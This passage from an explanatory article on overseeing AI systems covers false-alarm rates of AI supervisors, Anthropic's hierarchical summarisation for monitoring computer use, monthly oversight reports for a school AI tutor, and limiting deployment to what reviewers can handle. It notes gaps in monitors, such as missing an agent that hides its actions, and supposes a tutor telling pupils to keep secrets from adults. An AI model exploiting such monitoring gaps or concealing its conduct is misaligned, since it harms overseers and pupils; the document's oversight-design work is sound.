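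The false alarm figures are rough, since 2 out of 25 is consistent with a true rate from 1% to 26%. Failures were also unusually common in this test, so in ordinary use a larger share of the interventions would be false alarms. The agents made honest mistakes, so the test doesn't show how the supervisors would handle an agent that hides what it's doing.

Long records remain difficult for AI monitors in general. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), monitors usually did better when the researchers organised the record around the agent's behaviour and the evidence for it. But a monitor could find the right evidence and still misunderstand the decision.

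### Summaries of many conversations

Some problems are invisible in any single conversation. One request to click a button on a website looks harmless, but thousands may come from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looked for such patterns among people who let its model Claude operate a computer.

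A model first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), covering what the user wanted and what happened. It then combines hundreds of those summaries, usually all from one user, into a report on the overall pattern. In the report, it rates the potential harm and cites typical interactions. If a reviewer agrees that something looks wrong, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

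The random sample is a good safeguard against a report that cites only the examples supporting its conclusion. The method also found users trying to buy ingredients for explosives, a danger not listed in its instructions.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. At that rate, a report built from 300 summaries would include about 12 that weren't accurate enough, though most might not affect its conclusion. Sumers and colleagues found the overall reports "highly reliable" in practice but gave no comparable figure for them. Reviewers opened the originals only when a report looked suspicious, so they wouldn't have caught a report that wrongly made a user look harmless.

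Anthropic has since used filtering and summaries to monitor its own agents as well. Its staff now read only a small number of records, which indicates how much work this saves, but that number doesn't measure how many problems staff miss as a result.

Lay overseers could get a simpler version. A head teacher might receive a monthly report that the AI tutor had, on four occasions since its last update and never before it, told pupils to keep a secret from adults. She could act on that without reading any conversations. The report should give rates as well as counts. If alerts double from 10 to 20 while conversations grow from 10,000 to 100,000, the rate has fallen by four-fifths, which could mean that pupils are doing better or that the detector is missing more.

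If a report says that two pupils in a class of 28 asked about self-harm, staff may try to guess who they were, so the school should combine classes before it reports numbers that low. The summaries need the same access rules as the conversations, as they have at Anthropic. A monthly report comes too late for a pupil who needs help tonight, so it can only supplement the alerts.

### Using only as much AI as people can oversee

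If the queue is still too long, the organisation can limit how much the AI does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists a narrower deployment among the possible responses when a monitor's performance gets worse. The limit is easy to calculate:

most conversations a day = cases reviewers can read a day / cases per conversation

In the schools' example, the two reviewers can read 85 cases a day, and 100,000 conversations produce 400 cases, so they can oversee about 21,000 conversations a day. A pre-reviewer that forwarded only 180 of the 400 cases would raise this to about 47,000, still less than half of what the schools want.

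The schools could open the tutor to one year group at a time, restrict it to homework, or close it at hours when nobody can answer an alert. A company could let its agent draft refunds but not pay them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly proposes defining in advance what an agent may do without approval and saving people's attention for decisions that need it.

Limits like these are unpopular because the AI is often useful to the people who lose access. They can also reduce oversight. A pupil who finds the school's AI tutor closed at midnight may open a general chatbot instead, and nobody at the school would get an alert about that conversation.
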